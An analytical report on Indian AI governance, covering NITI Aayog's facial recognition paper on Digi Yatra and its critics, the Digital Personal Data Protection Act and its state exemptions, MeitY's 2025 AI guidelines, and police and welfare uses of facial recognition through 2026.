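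### NITI Aayog's part in the scheme

NITI Aayog chose Digi Yatra because facial recognition carries known risks and the government had promised to use AI responsibly. The scheme was a fairly easy test because it was voluntary, relied mainly on verification, and had a written policy that an outsider could compare with the principles. Few police systems share these features, so a good result for Digi Yatra would reveal little about police use of the technology.

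NITI Aayog was also assessing a project it had helped to create. In 2021 the Digi Yatra Foundation asked it to find a start-up to build the system. NITI Aayog set up an expert committee, then ran a challenge with the foundation, Amazon Web Services and the Atal Innovation Mission, a government programme for start-ups. The Ministry of Civil Aviation, which had started Digi Yatra, also contributed to the paper.

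NITI Aayog described its role openly and identified real faults in the scheme in its table of recommendations. The paper recommends that public bodies continuously measure error rates, both overall and by demographic group, and disclose them, but its account of the challenge gives no error rate for the winning system.

NITI Aayog called the disclosure of Digi Yatra's workings in the scheme's policy "a strong positive", but it relied on version 7.5 of that policy, dated March 2021. Jain reported in *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper* that no official source had made this version public. The critics had to work from version 5.2, from 2018, so some of their criticisms, such as those about registration kiosks at the airport, may apply to an older design.

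### The police systems

Jain was summarising a response that IFF wrote with Anupam Guha, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, and sent on 28 November 2022. IFF and Guha mainly objected that NITI Aayog had examined an airport scheme but largely left out police use of facial recognition. Through its tracking project, IFF had counted at least 29 facial recognition projects run by state and city police, in addition to a national system that the National Crime Records Bureau was developing.

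The objection is right about the recommendations but too strong about the rest of the paper. NITI Aayog wrote that misidentification by security systems could lead to "gross violations" of the right to life and liberty, and that governments around the world had used facial recognition to suppress protest. Eight of the 17 Indian systems the paper lists were for law enforcement or surveillance, including Surat's live matching of camera feeds against a watchlist. But none of the paper's recommendations deals specifically with the police.

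It had the material for some. In its survey of foreign law, NITI Aayog identified three common elements: limits on the purposes of facial recognition, authorisation before use, and safeguards such as records and human review. It did not propose a law for India with these elements. (The survey also overstates a 2020 ruling by the UK Court of Appeal, which found one Welsh force's use of live facial recognition unlawful, not the technology as such.)

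NITI Aayog wrote in the introduction that facial recognition should be voluntary and should "at no time" become mandatory. A watchlist search cannot meet this condition, because a suspect will not volunteer and passers-by have no chance to refuse. Applied consistently, the principle would rule out most of the police systems on NITI Aayog's own list. NITI Aayog instead recommended that governments be open about their systems, with an exception for urgent surveillance during a security threat or "law-and-order situation".

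IFF and Guha wanted a complete ban on police use of facial recognition. Jain argued that even a good data protection law would not make it safe, because Indian policing is "inherently flawed" and the damage to people's rights would be irreversible. This argument is strongest for live surveillance, which scans everyone in view. It is weaker for a search that begins with one photograph after a crime, or for Telangana's Darpan system, which the police use to identify missing children. Jain does not discuss in the summary whether the ban should cover these uses. However, a ban would be easier to enforce than conditions that the police apply to themselves.

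### Function creep and emotion recognition

Function creep is the use of data or a system for purposes other than the one it was introduced for. Jain acknowledged that NITI Aayog had discussed the reuse of facial data, which it called "purpose creep", but objected that NITI Aayog had provided no safeguards. Jain also argued that the problem goes beyond data, because once facial recognition cameras are normal in one public place, officials may install them elsewhere without anyone asking whether the new use is justified.

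The charge is too strong when applied to data. NITI Aayog wanted developers to obtain explicit consent for each new purpose and passengers to be able to withdraw consent or delete their data. It also wanted any data sharing with security agencies to satisfy the Puttaswamy test. But it suggested that an ethics committee define the security exceptions and draft the rules for sharing, and a committee cannot supply the basis in law that the test requires.

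IFF and Guha were right about the spread of systems. They asked for a framework to assess public uses case by case, but NITI Aayog did not propose a procedure for deciding whether a new use should go ahead at all. One of NITI Aayog's suggestions could make function creep worse. It described access to a "pan-India database of facial information and biometrics" as essential to reducing bias among India's many communities. Such a database might improve accuracy, but it would also be ideal for identifying people without their consent.

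Jain also criticised NITI Aayog for ignoring emotion recognition, software that claims to infer feelings from facial expressions. Jain called it pseudoscience, because people and cultures express emotions differently, and warned that employers wanted to use it to manage staff. IFF and Guha asked for a ban on emotion recognition as well. The technology can use the same cameras and images as facial recognition, so a paper on the risks of facial recognition had good reason to mention it, even if the paper's focus was identifying people.

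### Are the errors random?

In the response, Jain also argued that facial recognition is "stochastic", meaning that it depends on probability, so training can reduce its errors but never eliminate them. Jain contrasted this with a deterministic system, which has only one possible output for each input.

By that definition, most facial recognition systems in use are deterministic. Training usually involves randomness, but once the model's internal values are fixed, the same two images will normally produce the same score. The input varies, though, because each gate takes a new photograph, in different light and with a different expression. "Stochastic" therefore describes the error rate across many faces and photographs better than it describes how the software works.

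Because the system's errors are not purely random, a passenger whose identity photograph is a poor likeness may be rejected repeatedly, and an innocent person who resembles a suspect may keep coming up in searches. But an auditor with the original images and software can usually reproduce an error, which would be much harder if the system behaved randomly.

IFF and Guha were still right that errors will remain, since no threshold separates all genuine matches from all false ones. Their second technical point was "brittleness", a system's tendency to fail abruptly on data unlike its training data. This is a real problem with masks, ageing or bad lighting, all of which NITI Aayog had discussed. But Jain's claim that these systems will "always breakdown" on new faces is wrong, because developers design them to compare people who were not in the training data, as phones do every day.

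NITI Aayog had also proposed a remedy it called "knowledge limits", under which a system should give no answer when its confidence is too low or when it is used outside the conditions it was designed for. This would reduce wrong answers but not eliminate them, because a system can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

### Explainable facial recognition

NITI Aayog wanted developers to build systems that could explain each result to an auditor or a judge. For facial recognition, the explanation would include a map of the parts of the face that contributed to a match. NITI Aayog suggested tools such as LIME, which makes small changes to an input, measures how the output changes, and builds a simpler model to approximate the decision.

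Jain replied that if the police arrest an innocent person, it makes no difference whether the software focused on the nose or the ears, and added that practically no one was using explainable deep learning outside research. The first objection is persuasive because a map of the face shows what influenced the score but not how likely the match is to be wrong. To judge that, a court would need the score, the threshold, the quality of both photographs and the system's error rate under similar conditions. NITI Aayog also required explanations to reflect the actual decision process, which an approximation such as LIME may not do.

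Explanations can still be useful. If a map shows that a match depended on a pair of glasses or a shadow, an investigator has a reason to distrust the match.

### The Bengaluru example

Jain doubted that Digi Yatra would save time, because facial recognition is less accurate for women and people of colour. Jain gave the example of a day in October 2022 when Bengaluru's airport handled 94,330 travellers, and assumed an error rate of 2%, at which the system would fail to verify about 1,886 of them.

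Jain's example assumes that every traveller uses a voluntary scheme and goes through only one check. If instead 30% of travellers, or 28,299 people, used it, and each went through four checks with an independent 2% chance of failure at each, the chance of failing at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. About 2,200 people would then fail at least one check, more than in Jain's example, though far fewer people used the scheme.

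Failures are unlikely to be independent, though. In the extreme case, the same 2% of users would fail all four checks, so only 566 people would be affected, but four times each. All these figures are illustrative rather than measured, and they may be too high because an airport's daily total normally includes arriving passengers, who have no boarding checks.

The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. Jain thought this rate was probably too low, but tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggest it was too high for verification. With good photographs, the leading algorithms wrongly reject well under 1% of pairs showing the same person. At 0.2% per check, the second illustration would give about 225 affected passengers instead of 2,200. Error rates may be higher at an airport than in a test, because passengers move and identity photographs can be old.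 But Jain's broader statement that accuracy outside the laboratory is "extremely low" does not fit verification of cooperative people, though it is more plausible for searches of poor camera footage.

In a 2019 study of demographic differences, NIST found that false match rates varied much more between groups than false rejection rates did. A false rejection delays a passenger, while a false match in a police search can get the wrong person arrested. The evidence on bias is therefore more worrying for police use than for airport queues. NITI Aayog itself cited Indian studies that found different error rates for men and women.

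Jain asked for an independent audit of the scheme's efficiency, which would be more conclusive than any of these calculations. The audit would have to compare the delays from failed checks with the time that other passengers save.

### From the draft to the white paper

Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Responsible AI for All*, the white paper that followed, is dated June 2023. Most of the text is the same, but several changes affect the disputed points.

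| Subject | Draft, November 2022 | White paper, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Asks for a regulator, penalties, remedies and protection against state agencies, including the police | Notes only that MeitY is involved in establishing a framework |
| Test for state use | The Puttaswamy test, plus a four-part test of proportionality from 2018 | The Puttaswamy test only |
| Agency to publish standards on bias, errors and explainability | "Must" | "May" |
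| Better Indian images for training and testing | "Must" | "Should" |
| Way to collect passengers' feedback | "Must" | "Should" |
| Explainable systems | Developers must build them | Kept, with audits and ethics committees in support |
| Openness about government systems | Exception for urgent surveillance | Exception kept |
| Harm to individuals | Complaints procedure and ombudsman | Adds rules on liability and possible compensation |
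| Responsibility for the contents | NITI Aayog's paper, with Vidhi as knowledge partner | A disclaimer assigns it to Vidhi |

The first change matters most. NITI Aayog had wanted the law to "adequately codify protections" for privacy against state agencies. That could leave room for narrow exemptions, so Jain slightly overstated its position in writing that it had opposed exemptions for these agencies. The white paper omits this demand and the call for rigorous standards for biometric data, but keeps a general sentence about the need for a strong data protection law.

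After the draft came out, MeitY published its own data protection bill, and Clause 18 would have let the central government exempt agencies of its choice. IFF and Guha asked NITI Aayog to revise its recommendation in light of the bill. NITI Aayog instead removed the part that conflicted with the ministry's plans. The bill had made its advice on state agencies more relevant, though the removal can be defended on the ground that MeitY was responsible for the law.

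The shorter test for state use is also weaker. It omits the 2018 version's requirement that no less intrusive measure would work equally well, which many camera systems could fail. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy kept this requirement in a table of legal risks but removed it from the recommendation that governments would follow. The recommendation also contains an apparent drafting error, present since 2022. Read literally, it means that applying the Puttaswamy test directly would "fail to align" with responsible AI.

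The change from "must" to weaker verbs affects only three recommendations for Digi Yatra, all on safety and reliability. Many others kept "must", including those on standards against bias and on sharing data with security agencies. But the weaker wording on the standards agency makes it easier to leave the job unassigned.

In two smaller cuts, the white paper omits the draft's statements that India has some of the most surveilled cities in the world and that cameras can capture faces "through covert means".

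Other changes improved the text. The white paper extends most of the recommendations to private companies and acknowledges that people may need compensation for financial loss. It is also more careful about Digi Yatra's benefits, and notes that the scheme was running at only three airports and that nobody had yet assessed its effect on service in depth. On explainability, it adds that users as well as operators should be able to understand the systems, which partly answers IFF and Guha. It does not recommend their proposed bans on police use and emotion recognition. It also does not summarise the public's comments or explain the changes.

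Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Responsible AI for All*, in a version labelled "research paper" and dated April 2024, repeats the note about MeitY's work on a framework. It still refers to a "prospective" data protection law, although Parliament had passed one eight months earlier.

The disclaimer leaves the status of the recommendations unclear. According to the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy white paper, NITI Aayog paid for the study but takes no responsibility for its findings or opinions. Yet the introduction presents it as the third paper in NITI Aayog's series. Outside authorship could have made the assessment of Digi Yatra more independent, but NITI Aayog had helped choose the system's developer and had issued the draft as its own. A department could now dismiss the recommendations on the grounds that NITI Aayog had not endorsed them.

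## From 2023 to 2026: a data protection law and voluntary AI guidelines

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) in August 2023, two months after the date on the facial recognition white paper. India now had the general data protection law that NITI Aayog's critics had said the country lacked in 2018, but it contained wide exemptions for the state. MeitY meanwhile took charge of AI policy, and in November 2025 it chose voluntary guidelines over a separate AI law.

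### Duties under the DPDP Act

The Act covers personal data in digital form. Most duties fall on the "data fiduciary", the company or public body that decides why and how to process the data. It must:

- explain what data it wants and why, and obtain consent unless the Act lists the use as one that needs none
- collect only the data necessary for the stated purpose, when it relies on consent
- keep the data secure, and report breaches to the regulator and the people affected
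- erase the data once the purpose has ended, unless another law requires it to keep them
- respond to complaints and to requests for access or correction

Penalties under the Act can reach ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees). The Act addresses two of the objections that CIS raised in 2018, on data minimisation and purpose limitation. It gives people no right to an explanation of an automated decision or to ask for a human to decide instead. Its closest equivalent to an AI audit applies only to data fiduciaries that the government designates as "significant", which must arrange yearly audits and check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights.

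The government notified the detailed rules on 14 November 2025, as Digital India (2025) announced. They set a phased start:

- **November 2025:** the Data Protection Board, which is the new regulator, and an amendment to the Right to Information Act
- **November 2026:** registration of "consent managers", firms through which people can give and withdraw consent
- **May 2027:** the main duties, people's rights over their data, and the exemptions

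On this timetable, the Act's main duties are still not in force in December 2026, more than three years after Parliament passed it. The Digi Yatra Foundation remains under the 2011 data rules until May 2027.

### The exemptions for state bodies

Section 17(2) lets the central government exempt any state body from the entire Act. The permitted grounds include national security, public order and friendly relations with other countries. IFF had objected to the same power in Clause 18 of the 2022 bill. Parliament kept the power and extended the exemption to the central government's own use of any data that an exempt body passes to it.

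An intelligence agency cannot ask a suspect for consent, so some exemption is reasonable. But section 17(2) removes even the duty to keep data secure, and it requires no judge or independent body to approve or review an exemption. The Srikrishna Committee's much stricter draft bill of 2018 allowed processing for state security only under a law made by Parliament, and only where necessary and proportionate. Those conditions closely followed the Puttaswamy test.

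The police may not need a notification under section 17(2), because most duties already don't apply under section 17(1)(c) to anyone who processes data to prevent, detect or investigate an offence. The main duty that remains is to keep the data secure.

The table compares the Act with NITI Aayog's recommendations in the facial recognition draft of November 2022.

| NITI Aayog's recommendation | DPDP Act |
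|---|---|
| A regulator | A Data Protection Board, whose members the central government appoints |
| Penalties | Up to ₹250 crore, paid to the state |
| Remedies | Correction, erasure and complaints, but no compensation |
| Rigorous standards for biometric data | No special category for biometric data |
| Protection against state agencies, including the police | Exemptions under sections 17(1)(c) and 17(2) |

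The Act is a step backwards on compensation, because from May 2027 it will repeal a provision of the Information Technology Act that lets people claim compensation from companies whose careless security causes them loss.

The two exemptions only lift duties and do not authorise surveillance, so a police force that scans crowds would still need another law to pass the first step of the Puttaswamy test.

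### The Supreme Court challenge

On 2 February 2026 Venkatesh Nayak, a right-to-information campaigner, asked the Supreme Court to strike down both exemptions and several other provisions, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*. Two of the other provisions let the central government demand information from companies and forbid a company to tell the people concerned. Nayak invokes the proportionality test from *Puttaswamy* in his petition, according to a case brief by DSCI, an industry body for data protection.

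The court agreed to hear the case on 16 February but refused to suspend the provisions in the meantime. Rediff's *SC to hear pleas against Digital Personal Data Protection Act* (2026) reports that the judges said they would not block a regime Parliament had introduced without first hearing the arguments. They also considered the questions important enough for a larger bench, according to Fox Mandal's *Supreme Court Hearing DPDP Act Challenges to RTI*.

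News publishers joined the challenge in October, objecting that the Act has no separate exemption for public-interest journalism (Kumar, *DPDP Act faces questions over its impact on press freedom*, 2026). The court issued notice to the government and listed their petition with the others for 17 November (Deccan Chronicle, *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law*, 2026).

Much of the argument in court has concerned the Right to Information Act. Officials could previously withhold personal information only if it had no connection with public activity or if releasing it would invade someone's privacy without good reason. The DPDP Act removed these conditions, so officials may now refuse simply because the information is personal. Another section of the Right to Information Act still allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm, so critics overstate the change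 when they call it a blanket ban. The government relies on that section in its defence.

The change could nevertheless make automated welfare systems harder to check. To find out whether software has wrongly removed people from a pension list, a researcher needs to compare the names on the old and new lists, and officials can now more easily refuse to release those lists.

Private companies own about 75% of the foundation that runs Digi Yatra, which puts the foundation outside the Right to Information Act, according to Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026). IFF also says that passengers across India have been pushed into enrolling, although the scheme is officially voluntary. If that is right, it undermines the main reason for treating Digi Yatra as a low-risk use of facial recognition.

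### From NITI Aayog to MeitY

MeitY set up a subcommittee on AI governance in November 2023 and published its draft report in January 2025. The subcommittee aimed to align the draft's principles with the work of NITI Aayog, NASSCOM and the OECD, according to the Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025). MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions on the draft.

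In its submission, IT for Change, a research and advocacy group in Bengaluru, cited NITI Aayog's principles and asked MeitY to take an "integrated and indivisible human rights approach" to the development, deployment and use of AI. The principles had no legal force, but critics could use them to ask MeitY to honour what another part of the government had already accepted.

The Centre for Internet and Society told MeitY that developers and officials struggle to apply general principles without specific instructions. It also wanted people to have rights and means of redress. It proposed a cap on industry representatives in the technical secretariat that would advise on AI policy, citing the risk of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain control over the regulator.

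MeitY published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. Two members of the drafting committee were fellows of NITI Aayog, and no member came from a digital rights group. The guidelines name MeitY as the ministry responsible for AI governance and list NITI Aayog among the advisory bodies. They cite NITI Aayog's 2020 paper on a system for sharing data with consent, but none of its Responsible AI papers.

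The seven principles, or "sutras", come instead from a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, which wrote them for the financial sector:

1. Trust is the foundation
2. People first
3. Innovation over restraint
4. Fairness and equity
5. Accountability
6. Understandable by design
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability

Fairness, accountability and safety were also on NITI Aayog's list. The new list omits privacy, which NITI Aayog had treated as a separate principle, although the guidelines discuss it elsewhere. The guidelines also drop the explicit link between the principles and the Constitution.

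The third principle is the most disputed. MeitY wrote that, all other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over "cautionary restraint". IFF read this as a presumption in favour of deployment, in an article that The Wire republished as *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*. Taken literally, the principle applies only when other considerations are equal. But an official can easily treat them as equal when nobody yet knows how much harm a system will do, so IFF's reading is plausible in practice.

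### The government's reasons for not proposing an AI law

MeitY's committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". Its main reason was that existing laws cover many harms. For example, the criminal code and the Information Technology Act apply to someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake, and the DPDP Act governs the use of personal data to train AI models.

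The committee accepted that existing law had gaps. Indian law prohibits tests to determine the sex of a foetus, because some families abort female foetuses. An AI model that reads medical scans might reveal the sex, so the committee wanted the government to review that law. It preferred targeted amendments of this kind to one general statute.

The committee's other reasons were that heavy compliance costs could hold back a young industry and that India had little systematic evidence of the harm AI was doing there. It therefore proposed a national database of AI incidents, where organisations could report problems without fear of penalties. Voluntary codes, audits and transparency reports would provide further evidence, and regulators could later make some of these measures compulsory. The committee also recommended complaint procedures and human oversight in sensitive sectors.

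This is a reasonable case for not rushing into a general law, but it depends on existing laws doing what the committee believed they did, and the committee overstated the protections in the DPDP Act. The guidelines say that the Act prohibits processing without consent and requires safeguards for sensitive data, but the Act permits several uses without consent, including the delivery of state benefits, and has no category of sensitive data.

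The incident database records harm only after it has happened, a weakness CIS had pointed out in the January draft. CIS also noted that public bodies often buy their AI systems and may not understand them well enough to recognise the risks.

The government has been more willing to regulate some kinds of AI than others. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that it had swung between hands-off and interventionist approaches since 2022. In February 2026 MeitY issued binding rules on realistic synthetic images, video and audio. Private platforms must label such content, and must disable access to unlawful items within three hours of a court or government order. Police forces and welfare departments, by contrast, received only voluntary guidance on their own use of AI.

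Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics, has said that the guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, ANI reported. The guidelines recommend extra safeguards for high-risk uses, but they have no legal force, so any binding restriction must come from a law.

The Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill 2025 would create such restrictions. It proposes an ethics committee, bias audits and limits on surveillance, but Parliament had not passed it when Global Voices described it in April 2026. It is a private member's bill, and Parliament has not passed one since 1970.

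### Oversight, liability and proof

IFF and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a think tank in Washington, made three main criticisms of the guidelines in a February 2026 report, *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding*.

The guidelines do not recommend any independent body to supervise AI in welfare or policing. They propose an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. Like the advisory council that NITI Aayog proposed in 2020, the group would not hear individual complaints. NITI Aayog's council would have had seats for civil society, but the suggested members of the new group all come from government bodies and regulators.

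IFF overstated MeitY's role when it said the ministry would have administrative control of all the new bodies. The principal scientific adviser would chair the group, and several other ministries would belong to it. But one of those ministries is the Home Ministry, which controls the Delhi Police. None of the bodies would have independence guaranteed by law, or clear power to stop a harmful government system.

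The guidelines favour "graded" liability, which would depend on a company's role, the level of risk and the care it took. CSOH and IFF objected that this does not settle who is responsible in a real case. If recruitment software discriminates, the developer may be at fault for failing to test it, or the employer for relying on it without checking. The committee left this question to later work.

A rejected job applicant would first have to discover that the employer had used AI, then gather evidence of discrimination and go to court. Claimants normally bear the burden of proof, but here the employer and developer hold the evidence, and the guidelines do not require them to disclose it to the applicant.

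The guidelines give discrimination by recruitment software as an example and list four laws for it, which deal with disability, transgender people, wages, and atrocities against Dalits and Adivasis (officially, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes). Even if better enforced, none of the four would protect a Muslim applicant whom a private employer's software rejected because of religion.

CSOH and IFF also renewed the objection to using India as a test-bed. They cited a study of AI diagnostic tools in Indian healthcare, which found that providers collected training data while treating patients. Patients from poor and rural areas were told little, and any consent they gave was neither informed nor free. The finding supports the concern CIS raised in 2018, but the study covers only healthcare and doesn't show how common the practice is in other fields.

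### Facial recognition for food rations

The central government's take-home food rations programme serves pregnant women, new mothers and young children. From July 2025 the Ministry of Women and Child Development made facial recognition compulsory for people collecting the rations, which NITI Aayog's 2022 draft had advised against.

The system uses verification, which NITI Aayog considered the less risky type of facial recognition. The woman collecting the food must also enter a code sent to the mobile number linked to her Aadhaar record. CSOH and IFF reported that the number may be out of date or belong to a male relative, and that the app works badly in poor light or without a good connection. Childcare workers' unions have challenged the order in the Bombay High Court.

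Global Voices reported that almost half of those entitled to food had not received it by the end of 2025, and blamed failed face matches. The programme covers about 47 million people, so the figure would mean that millions went without. But missing phones, failed codes and incomplete registration could account for part of it, and the article does not separate these causes. The distinction matters for the remedy, because a more accurate algorithm would not help a woman who has no phone.

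Similar errors occurred in Haryana, where officials stopped widows' and old-age pensions after a state database of families wrongly recorded people as dead or ineligible, according to CSOH and IFF. NITI Aayog had recommended in 2021 that public bodies provide accessible complaints procedures, but these pensioners still had to prove they were entitled to the money.

### Police cameras at the 2026 AI summit

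India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, with inclusive growth and ethical deployment among its themes. Delhi Police used facial recognition to protect it. Global Voices reported the scale of the operation:

- 500 cameras at the venue
- more than 4,000 AI-enabled cameras across the city
- 32 control rooms
- more than 20,000 personnel, some with AI-enabled smart glasses

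The system compared faces in live video with police databases and sent an alert when it found a match, which is identification rather than verification. The databases included suspects, people whom the police had flagged over public order, and repeat protesters.

Protecting a summit full of political leaders is a legitimate aim. A search for a few people who had made credible threats, limited to the venue and to five days, might be proportionate. Searching a whole city for people because they have often protested is much harder to justify, since the Constitution protects peaceful assembly.

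The legal basis for police facial recognition is weaker still. CSOH and IFF describe it as operating in a complete legal vacuum, which slightly overstates the case. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022 lets the police photograph people they have arrested and keep the records for 75 years. Some of the stored images may therefore have been collected under the Act, but it does not authorise the police to scan everyone on a street.

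The Delhi system is also a clear case of function creep. The police acquired it to find missing children, but later used it to monitor the 2019 protests against a new citizenship law. Newspaper reporters found that the police kept sets of photographs with labels such as "habitual protesters".

The summit was a good test of NITI Aayog's principles because the government had good reason to show its foreign guests that it used AI responsibly. The principles do not seem to have constrained the police. NITI Aayog's 2022 draft had left room for this by exempting urgent surveillance during a security threat from its advice on openness. But a summit planned months in advance was hardly an emergency, and the police could have published the rules for the watchlist and the system's error rates before it began.

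Police forces elsewhere are adopting less proven tools. The chief minister of Maharashtra announced software that would analyse people's speech to help identify illegal immigrants from Bangladesh. The minister said the software was 60% accurate and promised 100% accuracy within months. Linguists doubt that such a tool can work at all, because people on both sides of the border speak the same dialects of Bengali. CSOH and IFF called for a ban on predictive policing and on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and for independent oversight of every AI system that public authorities use.

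### NITI Aayog's later reports

NITI Aayog's own AI work again focused on growth. In September 2025 it published *AI for Viksit Bharat* with the consulting firm McKinsey, which had also contributed to the 2018 strategy. ("Viksit Bharat", or "developed India", is the government's goal for 2047.) The report estimated that faster adoption of AI across industries could add $500–600 billion to India's economy by 2035. This figure is a projection of what industries might gain if adoption goes well, so it does not show whether the benefits would outweigh harms such as wrongful exclusion from welfare.

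*AI for Inclusive Societal Development*, a roadmap on India's 490 million informal workers, followed in October. In it, NITI Aayog proposed a national mission, Digital ShramSetu, to bring these workers tools such as voice assistants for people who cannot read and digital contracts that trigger prompt payment. The roadmap addresses Aneja's 2019 point about people who leave few digital records. But the proposal involves collecting more data about them, so its safety depends partly on the DPDP Act, whose main duties do not begin until May 2027.

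NITI Aayog has not disowned its earlier papers. NITI Aayog's *Information Disclosed on own Initiative* (June 2025) lists the 2018 strategy, both parts of the approach document and the paper on facial recognition, despite the disclaimer in the 2023 white paper.
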